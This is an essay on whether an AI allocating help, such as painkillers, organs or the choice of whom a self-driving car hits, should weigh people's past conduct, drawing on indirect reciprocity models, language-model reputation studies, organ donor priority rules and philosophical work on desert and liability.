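A machine could favour Ana without believing that she deserves anything, or that her welfare is worth more than Ben's. It would only have to believe that favouring kind people leaves less suffering in the world. Cooper relied on this argument when commenters challenged his proposal. In full, it goes like this:

1. Everyone's suffering counts equally.
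2. People behave better if they expect good conduct to bring them more help.
3. Kind people pass on some of the help they get.
4. Cruel people use some of the help they get to hurt others.
5. Together, these effects prevent more suffering than the machine allows when it passes over someone who needs the help more.

If all this is true, the machine should often treat Ana better than Ben even though their pain counts the same.

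On this view, an AI should consider Ana's good record for two reasons. Rewarding it encourages her and others to keep behaving well, and the record helps the AI predict what she will do with the help. If Ben was cruel but reformed last year, the prediction no longer counts against him, but the AI may still have to pass him over to discourage cruelty. The prediction also matters more for some kinds of help than for others. It matters for money, which Ana could share with her neighbours and Ben could use to torment his, but it matters less for a painkiller, which either of them could use for little except relieving their own pain.

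### Desert as a useful incentive

In one chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held both that one person's happiness counts for exactly as much as the same amount of another's and that people deserve good if they do right and evil if they do wrong. He included returning good for good and evil for evil among the rules of justice, which he thought get their authority from their usefulness. He also thought that someone who accepts benefits and then refuses to return them does real harm by disappointing a natural expectation.

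Henry Sidgwick argued more bluntly in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that if all our choices have prior causes, only a utilitarian meaning of desert is tenable. On this view, to say that Ana deserves a reward is to say that rewarding her is useful, because she and others will then expect similar rewards for similar services. This avoids Cooper's problem of denying free will while still saying that torturers deserve to suffer.

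On Sidgwick's account, Ana seems to deserve nothing extra if nobody will ever learn who got the painkiller. A defender can reply that people respond to the machine's general rule as well as to its individual choices. Most decisions about who gets help are private. If people knew that the machine ignored conduct whenever it acted in private, they would know that it rarely rewarded kindness. The machine may therefore have a reason to favour Ana even in secret, so that its announced rule is true. But this reason holds only if the rule does enough good overall to justify the cases where it does none.

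### Helping people who have helped others

Biologists and economists study a similar incentive called indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who are known to have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled it in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* with a simple game. The computer repeatedly picks two players at random and lets one, the donor, help the other. Helping costs the donor $c$ and gives the recipient a larger benefit $b$. Two players rarely meet again, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. But each player has a public score, which rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse.

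Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring, who copy their strategy. In one run with 100 players, where the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper lost, every player had adopted the strategy of helping anybody whose score was zero or above after 166 generations.

We can work out roughly when this kind of cooperation lasts. Suppose almost everyone is a discriminator, who helps unless they know that the recipient is a defector, meaning someone who never helps. Let $q$ be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator pays $c$ and receives $b$. A defector pays nothing, and receives $b$ only from donors who don't know about him, which happens with probability $1-q$. (*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses the same payoffs.) Defection doesn't pay if

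$$b-c > (1-q)b.$$

Subtracting $b$ from both sides gives $-c > -qb$, and so

$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

If a donor gives up 1 unit to bring the recipient 5, donors must know the recipient's reputation more than a fifth of the time. Nowak and Sigmund derive this condition by tracking how reputations change from round to round. They also find that people must interact for more than $(bq+c)/(bq-c)$ rounds on average, where $b$ is the recipient's gain, $c$ is what the donor gives up, and $q$ is the fraction of reputations donors know. That is about 2.3 rounds in this example if donors know half of all reputations.

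This is harder in large groups, because each person sees a smaller share of others' acts. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, but only 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. A machine that recorded everyone's conduct could raise $q$ in a city of millions, where gossip would reach very few people. This is probably the best reason to think an AI could make moral incentives work better than they do now.

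The model also contains a warning for a machine that helps everyone equally. In longer simulations, cooperation kept collapsing and recovering. When there were no defectors around, players who helped everyone did as well as discriminators, and their numbers could grow by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting them. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that discriminators must make up more than

$$\frac{c(2-w)}{bwq}$$

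of the population to keep defectors out, where $w$ is the chance of another round. If helping costs 1 and brings 5, everyone's reputation is known, and $w$ is 0.9, the threshold is about 24 per cent. If donors know only half of all reputations, it is about 49 per cent.

By this arithmetic, a machine could help everyone equally without destroying cooperation if enough other donors were still selective. Helping everyone equally would be much less safe if the machine supplied most of the help people received. But the machine would not have to go as far as the model's discriminators, which refuse to help defectors at all and so waste the benefit. If it has one dose, and Ana needs it as much as Ben does, it can give the dose to Ana instead of Ben without losing any of the benefit.

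People respond to reputations in roughly this way. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, review experiments in which strangers could give each other money but never met the same person with the roles reversed. Players with better reputations received more, and players gave more when they knew that others would see their own. But many also gave when nobody would find out, so incentives can't explain all of their generosity. The most generous players were the least attentive to whether recipients had been generous. This complicates the premise that helping kind people multiplies the benefit, because although Ana may well pass on what she gets, some of it could go to Ben.

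### When reputations are wrong

Scoring people only by whether they helped is flawed because a donor who refuses to help a defector loses reputation, just as the defector did. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists found such scoring couldn't keep cooperation stable once people sometimes failed to give help they had intended to give.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for better rules and found eight, now called the leading eight, that sustain full cooperation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what these rules have in common. Good people help good people and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse to help a bad one without becoming bad, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good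 one.

The chance to recover is important if the purpose is to change behaviour. If the weight the AI gave Ben depended on his whole life, and he had been cruel for forty years, one more kind act would hardly change it, so he would have little reason to be kind. An incentive works better if old misdeeds gradually stop counting. Someone who thinks Ben simply deserves less weight doesn't have this reason to disregard them.

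Glynatsi and colleagues give exact conditions for rules to remain stable when observers make mistakes, but they assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. When people have separate opinions, one mistake can spread. Suppose Carla wrongly believes that Ana refused to help somebody, and so refuses to help Ana. Everyone who still thinks well of Ana now thinks badly of Carla. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight rules stop being stable when observers can misperceive what happened. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* suggests a possible remedy, giving people graded scores instead of labelling them good or bad.

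In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues connected this theory to AI. They gave 21 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a set of 43,200 short stories about people who helped or refused to help, and asked whether each person was good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad, but they disagreed about how to judge someone who helps or refuses to help a bad person. The researchers then simulated societies that followed different rules, in which the person helped gained five times what the helper gave up.

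| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing to help a bad person is | Average cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

The winning rule, Stern Judging, is so harsh that a nurse who gave Ben a painkiller would lose her own good reputation. The rule's success supports people who want the AI to discriminate, but it depends on everyone having the same opinions. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model whose judgements came close to Stern Judging, produced the most cooperation when opinions were shared and almost none when people judged separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was closer to Image Score, produced a moderate amount in both cases.

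A single machine with a single record would supply the shared opinions that Stern Judging needs, although everyone would then share its mistakes too. Several machines from rival companies would probably disagree about some people, and a harsh rule could then do more damage than a lenient one. (The figures also measure how often people help, not how much they suffer. A society could be very cooperative while leaving its outcasts in pain.)

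### Reputation among AI agents

AI systems now also play these games. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), Zhu, Lin and colleagues told language-model agents to maximise their own long-term gains and paired them so that no two could meet twice. Without gossip, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never helped. When recipients could gossip by posting public comments about how donors had treated them, OpenAI's o4-mini helped 98 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning mode 100 per cent, and the other two about 70 per cent.

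The gossip also worked against cheats. Agents gradually stopped helping an agent that always refused to help others. When two cheats praised each other and slandered everybody else, with most of the models the other agents still earned more than the cheats, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

But the agents behaved well only while it served their interests. When they knew when the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip. Zhu and colleagues prove that self-interested players should refuse in that case. They also show that in an endless game with public gossip, cooperation can survive if players value the next round at least $c/b$ as much as the present one.

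Other tests are less encouraging. *CoopEval (2026)* found that information about a partner's reputation did much less for cooperation than letting the same agents meet repeatedly. Its models were less helpful to agents that had cooperated in the last round than to agents with no history, and knowing more about a partner's past made the results slightly worse. In *SODE (2026)*, agents did cooperate more with high-reputation partners, and reasoning models were more selective. Public reputations can change how AI agents behave, but the effect depends heavily on the game and the model. None of these experiments tests whether people would behave better if a machine favoured those with good records.

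### Priority for registered organ donors

Organ transplants provide the closest real test. A few countries move people up the waiting list if they have agreed to donate their own organs after death. These rules reward one particular act, unlike policies on liver transplants for heavy drinkers, which are based on patients' responsibility for their own illness.

Albertsen (2023), in *Priority for organ donors in the allocation of organs*, describes Israel's rule giving registered organ donors priority for transplants. Parliament passed it in 2008 and it took effect in 2010. Patients who very urgently need a liver, lung or heart come first, whether or not they have registered, and donor priority only settles ties between them. For other patients, donor priority adds points to a score based on medical need and similar factors.

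| Organ | Range of the clinical score | Living donors and close relatives of deceased donors | People registered for at least three years | Close relatives of registered donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0 to 18 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Liver | 6 to 40 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Lung | 0 to 100 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

A registered donor with a kidney score of 10 would therefore rank ahead of an unregistered patient with a score of 11, but behind one with a score of 13. The rule is stricter for hearts, since all non-urgent patients without priority go to the bottom of the list. Children and people with limited cognitive abilities get the same priority as registered donors, but people who refuse to donate for religious reasons do not.

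Donations rose after the change. Jacob Lavee and colleagues reported in 2013 that the number of deceased donors rose from 7.8 per million people to 11.4 in 2011, and that registrations also increased. In 2016, Avraham Stoler and colleagues compared all requests to Israeli families from 1998 to 2015. Families agreed to donation 45.0 per cent of the time up to 2010 and 55.1 per cent from 2011.

The priority rule may not have caused all of the rise in consent to organ donation. Israel also passed a law on how doctors determine brain death, stopped insurers from paying for transplants abroad that involved organ trading, gave living donors more support, ran publicity campaigns and made registration easier. No comparable country without the rule serves as a control. Most of the rise in consent came from the families of people who had never registered. They may have been responding to the incentive,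 since consenting gives a family the highest level of priority, or to the publicity.

The timing of registrations is better evidence that people wanted the priority. People who registered before April 2012 qualified immediately, while those who registered later had to wait three years. Albertsen cites a study that found that registrations rose as that date approached. General goodwill towards transplant patients doesn't explain why people would hurry to meet the deadline.

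The evidence from Singapore and Chile is weaker. In 1987 Singapore introduced an opt-out system, in which the law treats everyone as a donor unless they object, and gave people who objected lower priority for transplants. Donations increased, but nobody can separate the effect of priority from the effect of presumed consent, and Albertsen (2017), in *Priority to Organ Donors*, calls the result a modest success. Chile introduced an opt-out system in 2010, and people opted out in very large numbers. It then added a priority rule, which stopped that trend. But keeping more people on the register doesn't necessarily produce more organs, particularly where families can refuse.

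The economists Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth avoided these complications by testing priority in a laboratory. Participants earned a little money in each round that they stayed "alive". They could lose a round to an event representing either brain death or kidney failure. Before each round, they chose whether to donate if they suffered the first. The instructions never mentioned organs. Albertsen reports that participants donated most often when donors had priority for the replacement kidneys.

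Kessler and Roth then tested a loophole like one in Israel, where a donor card let people agree to donation on condition that a clergyman chosen by their family approved it after their death. Someone could sign, gain priority, and count on the clergyman to refuse. When the laboratory game offered a similar loophole, most participants used it, and the increase in donation disappeared. When participants could also see how many others were using it, they donated even less than they had with no priority rule.

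That result is a serious problem for an AI that rewards good conduct. If people can get the reward without doing good, honest people may feel cheated and stop doing good too. Measures of general kindness would have many more loopholes than a donor card does.

Signing up as a donor also helps to relieve the shortage that the donor rules manage, since every extra donor may mean another transplant, whereas Ana's kindness to her neighbours doesn't produce more painkillers. Albertsen points out that organs would be an odd reward for good deeds in general, since only a fraction of people will ever need one. Painkillers have the same problem, because Ana gets her reward only if she is in pain.

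### When rewards make people behave worse

Rewards can also displace the motives that made people behave well, an effect economists call crowding out. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six centres and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they had paid for rather than an imposition on the teachers.

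In Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested the old worry that paying for blood discourages donors. They offered some people about seven dollars to become donors. The payment reduced the share of women who agreed from about half to under a third, but had no significant effect on men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared.

Crowding out is not inevitable, though. In 2013 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards for giving blood, such as gift cards and time off work. Of the 19 kinds of reward, 18 increased donations. These studies are better evidence about large schemes than the Swedish experiment, because they measured actual donations outside the laboratory. An AI that rewarded good conduct would probably increase whatever behaviour it rewarded.

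Rewarding good behaviour might still leave fewer people who do good when nobody is keeping track. It also makes people's motives harder to infer. If kind people get priority for medical care, a kind act could come from generosity or from a wish to secure future treatment. The AI would then be less able to predict which people will go on to help others if they are helped.

Passing Ben over could also work as a penalty. Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime far more effectively than the length of the sentence. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida, where expected sentences rise sharply on a person's eighteenth birthday, and found that offending fell by only about 2 per cent at that point.

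This suggests that cutting Ben's weight to a tenth would deter cruelty little better than a small but certain penalty. A machine might be unusually good at delivering such penalties, but they have a mixed record. A programme in Hawaii immediately jailed people on probation for a short time whenever they broke the rules, and in its first trial they were less than half as likely as others to be arrested again. When researchers repeated the programme in four other American states, it made no overall difference to reoffending.

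### What it costs to favour the well-behaved

Suppose an AI has 100 doses of a medicine and gives them to people with good records, who gain 6 units of relief each, rather than to people with bad records, who would gain 10. The doses then relieve 600 units of suffering instead of 1,000. The policy therefore reduces suffering overall only if the good conduct it encourages prevents more than 400 units of suffering.

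The loss is 4 units per dose, and only good conduct that would not have happened otherwise can offset it. If 90 of the 100 recipients would have behaved well anyway, and nobody else changes, the other 10 must each do more than 40 units of good to outweigh the loss. But people who never receive a dose may also behave better in the hope of getting one. If the rule affects a million people, improving each person's conduct by 0.0004 units would offset the loss.

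The calculation includes how the people helped would then affect others. Suppose relieving Ana of 6 units of suffering would enable her to spare other people 3, while relieving Ben of 10 would enable him to cause other people 2. Helping Ana would reduce total suffering by 9 and helping Ben would reduce it by 8, so the machine should choose Ana, even though it gives everyone's suffering full weight. If neither would affect anyone else and the choice would not weaken the incentive to behave well, it should choose Ben.

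The loss also depends on how much extra weight the machine gives to good conduct. Suppose each dose has one candidate with a good record and one with a bad record, and each would gain an amount that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the good record multiplies a candidate's weight by $r$, the expected loss over 100 doses is

$$\frac{500}{3}\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^2.$$

| Weight of the candidate with the good record | Doses out of 100 that go to candidates with good records | Relief lost |
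|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 55 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 19 |
| 2 | 75 | 42 |
| 5 | 90 | 107 |

A 10 per cent bonus loses very little relief, because it changes the decision only when the two candidates would gain almost the same amount. Doubling the weight moves about five times as many doses but loses thirty times as much relief. Since deterrence seems to depend more on certainty than on severity, there is a much better case for a small, dependable bonus than for counting Ana twice. The two points that a registered kidney donor gets in Israel are closer to such a bonus than to Cooper's car, which would run down a group of bullies to spare one kind child.

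Nobody knows how much a small bonus would improve people's conduct. The evidence from organ donation concerns a single, easily recorded act, and general kindness might respond much less. The benefits of the bonus would also have to outweigh the burden of watching people closely enough to know who had been kind.

### Less power or less relief

The premise that cruel people use what they get to do harm is most convincing when they get power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that people with strongly malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, have done enormous harm as political leaders and could do more with advanced AI. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to wider risks such as war is fairly weak, and that political instability or ideology may explain much of the harm.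 But the possible losses are so large that even a modest contribution from personality would matter.

Their main practical proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that people can't easily fake, and to use them on candidates for very powerful positions. They would also screen anyone whose judgements are used to train a highly capable AI. They compare this to a security clearance, which people accept for top-secret work but would find outrageous for an ordinary job. The most dangerous people are often good at hiding what they are like, and a government could misuse the tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

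A machine can do this screening without counting anyone's pain for less. Suppose Ben applies to run a town's water supply. The job would give him 10 units of enjoyment, but there is a 1 per cent chance that he would use it to cause 5,000 units of misery. The expected harm is 50 units, so a machine that gives everyone equal weight should turn him down. It should also turn Ana down if she poses the same risk.

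The painkiller is different because Ben can't use it against the town. If the machine denies it to him, he suffers and nobody is any safer. Mistakes also do more harm here, because an innocent person whose pain counts for less may go without relief for years, while one who fails a test for high office has to find another job. Althaus and Baumann limit their screening to highly influential positions, but a machine that discounted Ben's pain would apply a harsher policy to every patient.

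Relieving someone's pain can occasionally enable them to harm others. If only a bad back is stopping Ben from beating his family, treating it puts them in danger. The AI should then count that danger alongside his pain, but it would usually do better to treat him and protect his family than to leave him in pain to keep them safe.

The argument therefore strongly supports limiting the power of dangerous people, and gives some support to small rewards for specific good acts when candidates would benefit about equally. It gives very little support to counting Ben's pain half as much as Ana's. If Ben is dying in a hospice, he can no longer hurt anyone or change his ways, so withholding his painkiller could do good only by influencing how other people behave. Research on deterrence suggests that a harsh penalty at the end of life would have little influence on them.

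## The view that only responsibility for the present harm should count

Some people think that only responsibility for the present harm should count. Suppose Ben lets off a firework indoors for fun, and it burns both him and Ana. They are in equal pain, and an AI has one dose of painkiller. On this view, the AI should give the dose to Ana. If lightning had burned them instead, and Ben's only wrongdoing was cruelty to a colleague twenty years ago, the AI should toss a coin.

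They would say that the firework makes Ben liable, meaning he has lost his full claim to be spared this pain. Ben is the reason someone has to go without a painkiller, so it is fair that he is the one. His treatment of the colleague had nothing to do with the lightning.

Liability also has a different purpose from desert. If Ben deserves to suffer, his suffering achieves something even if it helps nobody, but if he is only liable, letting him suffer is justified only because it spares Ana. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground* illustrates this with a murderer whose victim is now certain to die. Harming the murderer can no longer save the victim, so he is not liable to defensive harm. By the same reasoning, if Ana turned out to be allergic to the painkiller, Ben should have it despite the firework.

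A machine that followed this view would not assign Ben one weight for all situations. It would count his relief for less than Ana's when the two competed for treatment for these burns, but if he later had a headache, it would count his relief as much as anyone's.

### From self-defence to organs

In *Justice and Liability in Organ Allocation*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan (2007) starts with a man running at you with a meat cleaver. You may kill him if nothing else will save you, and McMahan asks why. The reason can't simply be that he threatens you, because once you defend yourself you threaten him too, and that doesn't give him a right to kill you. He need not be to blame either, since most people think you could still defend yourself if he were attacking only because somebody would otherwise torture him to death.

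But suppose a villain has drugged the man's orange juice and now controls his body, while the man looks on helplessly. McMahan thinks that killing the man would then be like killing a bystander to save yourself, but that you could kill the villain if that would stop the attack. McMahan concludes that people are liable when they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, whether or not they carry it out themselves.

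He then works towards organ transplants through a series of cases:

1. A reckless driver is about to kill a pedestrian. She or anyone else may kill him if nothing else will save her.
2. A man has your liver cut out and transplanted into himself, and a device keeps you alive for a few days. You may take the liver back, although he is no longer attacking you and will die without it.
3. A reckless driver who is already at the top of the waiting list for a liver hits a pedestrian and destroys hers. One liver arrives that suits them both. It must go to her.
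4. A reckless driver injures only himself, and now needs a liver. The other candidate caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion as a small child. The liver should go to her.

In the third case, the driver has caused the pedestrian's need for a liver. McMahan says the driver doesn't deserve to die, or even to be passed over. But the driver has forced a choice between his life and the pedestrian's, so McMahan thinks he should be the one to go without the liver. If the liver didn't suit her, the driver would keep his place in the queue. McMahan would give her the liver even if the driver had been negligent rather than reckless.

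Doctors rarely if ever see such a case, but they see many patients who have damaged their own organs. McMahan argues that the driver in the fourth case has put himself in competition with the hepatitis patient. Each now threatens the other's chance of survival, but only the driver is responsible for the threat he poses.

This step is much less convincing than the others. The driver who hit the pedestrian destroyed her liver, whereas the hepatitis patient would have been just as ill if the other driver had stayed at home. The patient has lost only her place in the queue, and she would have lost just as much if a child born with liver disease had joined it. McMahan accepts that the difference matters to some extent. If surgeons could divide the liver, he would give part to the driver and part to the patient, ideally with the larger part going to the patient, but he would give none to a driver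 who had run someone down on purpose. When the liver can't be divided, he thinks even modest responsibility is enough to decide who gets it.

The argument may also justify too much. Suppose the reckless driver is healthy, and only his liver can save the pedestrian he hit. Taking it would legally be murder, and McMahan suspects that most people would agree that it is. But he finds it hard to explain why, when it would have been permissible to kill the driver a moment before the crash. A rule against cutting people open without their consent doesn't explain it, since that should also rule out blowing up the driver in his car. A machine that treated liability as the only moral consideration might therefore take Ben's liver for Ana. Its designers would need a separate rule that liability can change who gets help first but can't justify taking anyone's organs.

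### Livers for heavy drinkers

In *Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?*, the American doctors Moss and Siegler (1991) proposed that patients whose livers had failed because of alcoholism should rank below other patients for transplants. Donor livers were scarce. In 1985 liver disease killed 63,737 people in the United States, and at least 36,000 of those deaths were related to alcoholism, but surgeons performed fewer than 1,000 liver transplants. Patients with liver failure who didn't get a transplant died, because they had no equivalent of the dialysis that could keep kidney patients alive.

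Moss and Siegler accepted that alcoholism is a disease, and they blamed patients for failing to seek treatment, not for having it. Liver failure usually follows ten to twenty years of heavy drinking, and one review had found that more than two thirds of those who accepted therapy improved. They thought it fairer to give a first healthy liver to a child with a fatal bile duct disease than a second one to somebody born with a healthy liver.

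Because Moss and Siegler faulted patients for refusing treatment, they could make exceptions. A patient who had never been offered therapy and was now sober could be an acceptable candidate. Poor patients had a stronger claim than rich ones, since many treatment programmes were closed to people without money or insurance. Moss and Siegler also denied that some lives were worth more than others, so their proposal does not support ranking patients by kindness.

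They also argued that the public might stop supporting liver transplants if alcoholics received more than half of the organs. This argument has nothing to do with liability, because the public might object just as strongly to patients who had done nothing wrong.

One objection to the proposal is that addicts can't control their drinking. McMahan answers that many alcoholics do stop, and that most would if they knew that one more drink would kill them at once in agony. But this shows only that they would stop if death were immediate and certain, and death from liver failure is neither immediate nor certain. He also says that addiction reduces responsibility without removing it. That is more plausible, but his argument then depends heavily on his claim that a small amount of responsibility can decide who lives.

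Responsibility also requires people to know the risk. McMahan says that if scientists discovered tomorrow that broccoli destroys the liver, we wouldn't hold past broccoli eaters responsible for their illness. He thinks most drinkers know enough about the danger to be responsible. They probably do know enough about the danger to their livers, but fewer may realise that they could one day compete with a sick child for a transplant.

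The objection from unequal scrutiny is harder to answer. Smokers, skiers and people who eat badly also risk their health, and nobody proposes to put all of them at the back of a queue. Moss and Siegler replied that most other treatments are not scarce enough to force such choices. Donor hearts are, but Moss and Siegler argued that doctors can rarely trace heart disease to one habit. That makes drinkers easier to single out, but a drinker could still complain that he is losing his place because his fault is easy to detect. McMahan concedes that the complaint would be justified, and leaves the problem unsolved. He also concedes that responsibility can't guide medical decisions in general, because nobody could collect the facts about everyone's habits or work out how much each habit had contributed.

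Transplant practice has not followed the proposal. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver mainly by a score, based on blood tests, that estimates how soon they will die without one. The cause of the disease does not affect the score. But hospitals decide who joins the list, and for decades many required six months without alcohol. The usual reasons were medical. Some livers recover during that time, and doctors hoped the wait would show who was likely to drink again. Moss and Siegler cite an early group of transplant patients in which 11.5 per cent relapsed overall, compared with 43 per cent of those who had been sober for less than six months.

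The six-month rule has since weakened. In 2011 Philippe Mathurin and colleagues reported on 26 carefully selected patients in France and Belgium who received early transplants for severe alcoholic hepatitis. After six months, 77 per cent were alive, compared with 23 per cent of similar patients without a transplant. Many hospitals now accept such patients without the wait, and alcohol-related liver disease has become the most common reason for liver transplants in the United States. Doctors still ask about drinking and family support, but officially they do so to predict whether the new liver will last. Blame can still influence these predictions, since a doctor who disapproves of a patient may be quick to expect a relapse.

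### Who should be hit when a car can't stop

Automated vehicles raise the question of liability more sharply, because a car has to put someone in danger rather than withhold a treatment. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibited "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. A record of kindness or cruelty isn't on the list, but it would presumably count as a personal feature too. The same rule separately prohibits people involved in generating "mobility risks" from sacrificing people who aren't involved. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to put the commission's rules into effect.

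Like liability, the statement about risk depends on a person's part in the situation, but it doesn't mention fault. Even a careful passenger helps to create the risk by travelling by car, so her car may not run down an uninvolved pedestrian to save her. The commission also refused to require drivers and users to give up their own lives for others. These two commitments are hard to reconcile if the car can avoid the pedestrian only by going over a cliff.

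In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen gives fault more weight. He imagines three students who, racing home from a party, jump over a wall in front of a truck. The truck can hit them or swerve into Sven, who is walking along the footpath. Kauppinen thinks it should hit the students, because their recklessness created the danger. In a second version, three marathon runners take a wrong turn because of misleading signs and reasonably believe that the road is closed to traffic. Because they are not liable, he thinks the driver should swerve into the one man on the footpath.

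In Kauppinen's view, people are responsible for such a situation if they could have known that they were creating a significant risk, could have avoided it without an unreasonable burden, and acted voluntarily. He also discusses two people who push someone in front of a car over an insult. He thinks the driver should steer towards the pushers, even though two people might then die instead of one. This closely resembles Cooper's case of the child and the bullies. Kauppinen's theory therefore supports Cooper's second reason for driving into the bullies, that they had caused the danger, but gives no weight to the first, that they were vicious. It would also protect any bully who had only been standing nearby.

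But the students and the marathon runners could look much the same on a car's cameras. Kauppinen was writing when self-driving cars still sometimes misread traffic lights, and he thought they would be unable to distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake in time. He suggested humans might have to drive in crowded places, even if this meant more accidents overall. Better cameras would help only partly, because what the runners had reason to believe depends on signs the car may never have passed.

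### Why careful people should not pay for their care

A car that simply minimised harm would treat some careful people worse than careless ones. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a harm-minimising car would hit him, leaving him worse off because he took a sensible precaution.

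This could discourage people from wearing helmets. Zócalo Public Square reports an American safety agency's finding that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 per cent. If a helmet cuts the risk of dying in a crash by a fraction $r$, but makes a rider $k$ times as likely to be hit, wearing it increases the overall risk of death when

$$k(1-r) > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

On those figures, a helmet would start to do more harm than good once it made its wearer 1.28 to 1.72 times as likely to be hit. Choices between two riders would be far too rare to raise the risk that much, so helmets would still be worth wearing, but the rule would be unfair to a rider killed because of it.

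Lin notes that some people would rather target the rider without a helmet, because he has been reckless and deserves harm more. Responsibility for the present harm doesn't support this, because going without a helmet made him more vulnerable to injury, but neither rider caused the crash. The car could instead estimate the injuries as if both riders were wearing helmets. The choice would then be a tie, and neither rider would be targeted for wearing or not wearing a helmet. Some more people would die under this rule, since the car would sometimes hit the rider more likely to die.

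### Responsibility-sensitive and desert-sensitive justice

Carl Knight (2011), in *Responsibility, Desert, and Justice*, compares two theories of who should get what. Responsibility-sensitive justice makes people's shares depend on acts for which they are responsible, and desert-sensitive justice makes them depend on what people deserve. Knight thinks it is too simple to say that the first leaves people with the consequences of their choices while the second judges the moral quality of those choices. If justice meant leaving people with those consequences, a thief who freely chose to steal a wallet would be entitled to keep it.

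Both theories therefore require judging conduct, but the standards can differ. In responsibility-sensitive justice, the standard can be either prudence, meaning whether a choice was good for the person who made it, or morality, while in desert-sensitive justice it can only be morality. Somebody who gives up a comfortable job to teach in a poor country may be acting irresponsibly by the standard of prudence, but that can't make her undeserving.

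A cruel man who looks after his health is more prudent than a kind alcoholic but may be morally worse. McMahan, the leading defender of liability in organ allocation, describes a similar case, in which a convicted murderer caught hepatitis C from a childhood transfusion and a thoroughly nice person destroyed his own liver in one uncharacteristic episode of reckless driving. McMahan's argument favours the murderer. But he admits that his own intuition, all things considered, is that the nice person should get the liver, so he seems to think general desert matters too.

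Knight prefers desert, partly because he thinks it can be more merciful. Suppose an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and is badly injured in the crash he causes. Knight argues that under full responsibility-sensitive justice he would be refused even cheap treatment, because the injury is his own fault. A desert theorist can say that nobody deserves to go without such treatment, or that simply being a person counts in the driver's favour and partly offsets his wrong, leaving too little against him to justify refusing treatment.

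This objection is weaker against liability, which only gives the driver lower priority than someone who needs the same treatment and isn't at fault. If there is enough for both, he is treated too. But when far more people need livers than can get them, being last in line may be as bad as being refused.

Responsibility also gives no guidance when nobody is responsible. Knight points out that, taken strictly, it provides no reason to compensate someone hit by a meteorite, so its defenders usually add a principle of equality. The case of Ana and Ben after the lightning needs a similar addition. Neither is liable, and the machine tosses a coin only because it also accepts that their pain should otherwise count equally.

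### Small faults and lethal harms

A careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control through no fault of hers and is about to kill a pedestrian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that McMahan holds she is liable to be killed because she chose to drive knowing that driving carries some risk, though he doesn't think she is blameworthy. By contrast, he thinks a man whose phone call sets off a bomb isn't liable if he had no reason to suspect that a terrorist had tampered with his phone. Both did something ordinary and were extremely unlucky, so a tiny difference in what they could foresee decides whether it is permissible to kill them.

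Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people like the driver "minimally responsible" threateners, since they bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but are not culpable. Murray (2014), in *Moral Desert as a Supplementary Justification for Defensive Killing*, argues that McMahan's account is too harsh on them and that desert should have a small role in whether killing is permissible. Some philosophers protect the driver more simply, by holding that only people who are to blame can be liable. But then the pedestrian might not be allowed to defend herself, which many people also find hard to accept.

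Kauppinen suggests a way to give a small difference in responsibility less effect. Suppose a well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and must either hit a sunbather or fall into a ravine with its user. The user is slightly responsible because he chose to travel by car. Kauppinen proposes that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering the user and a one-fifth chance of endangering the sunbather.

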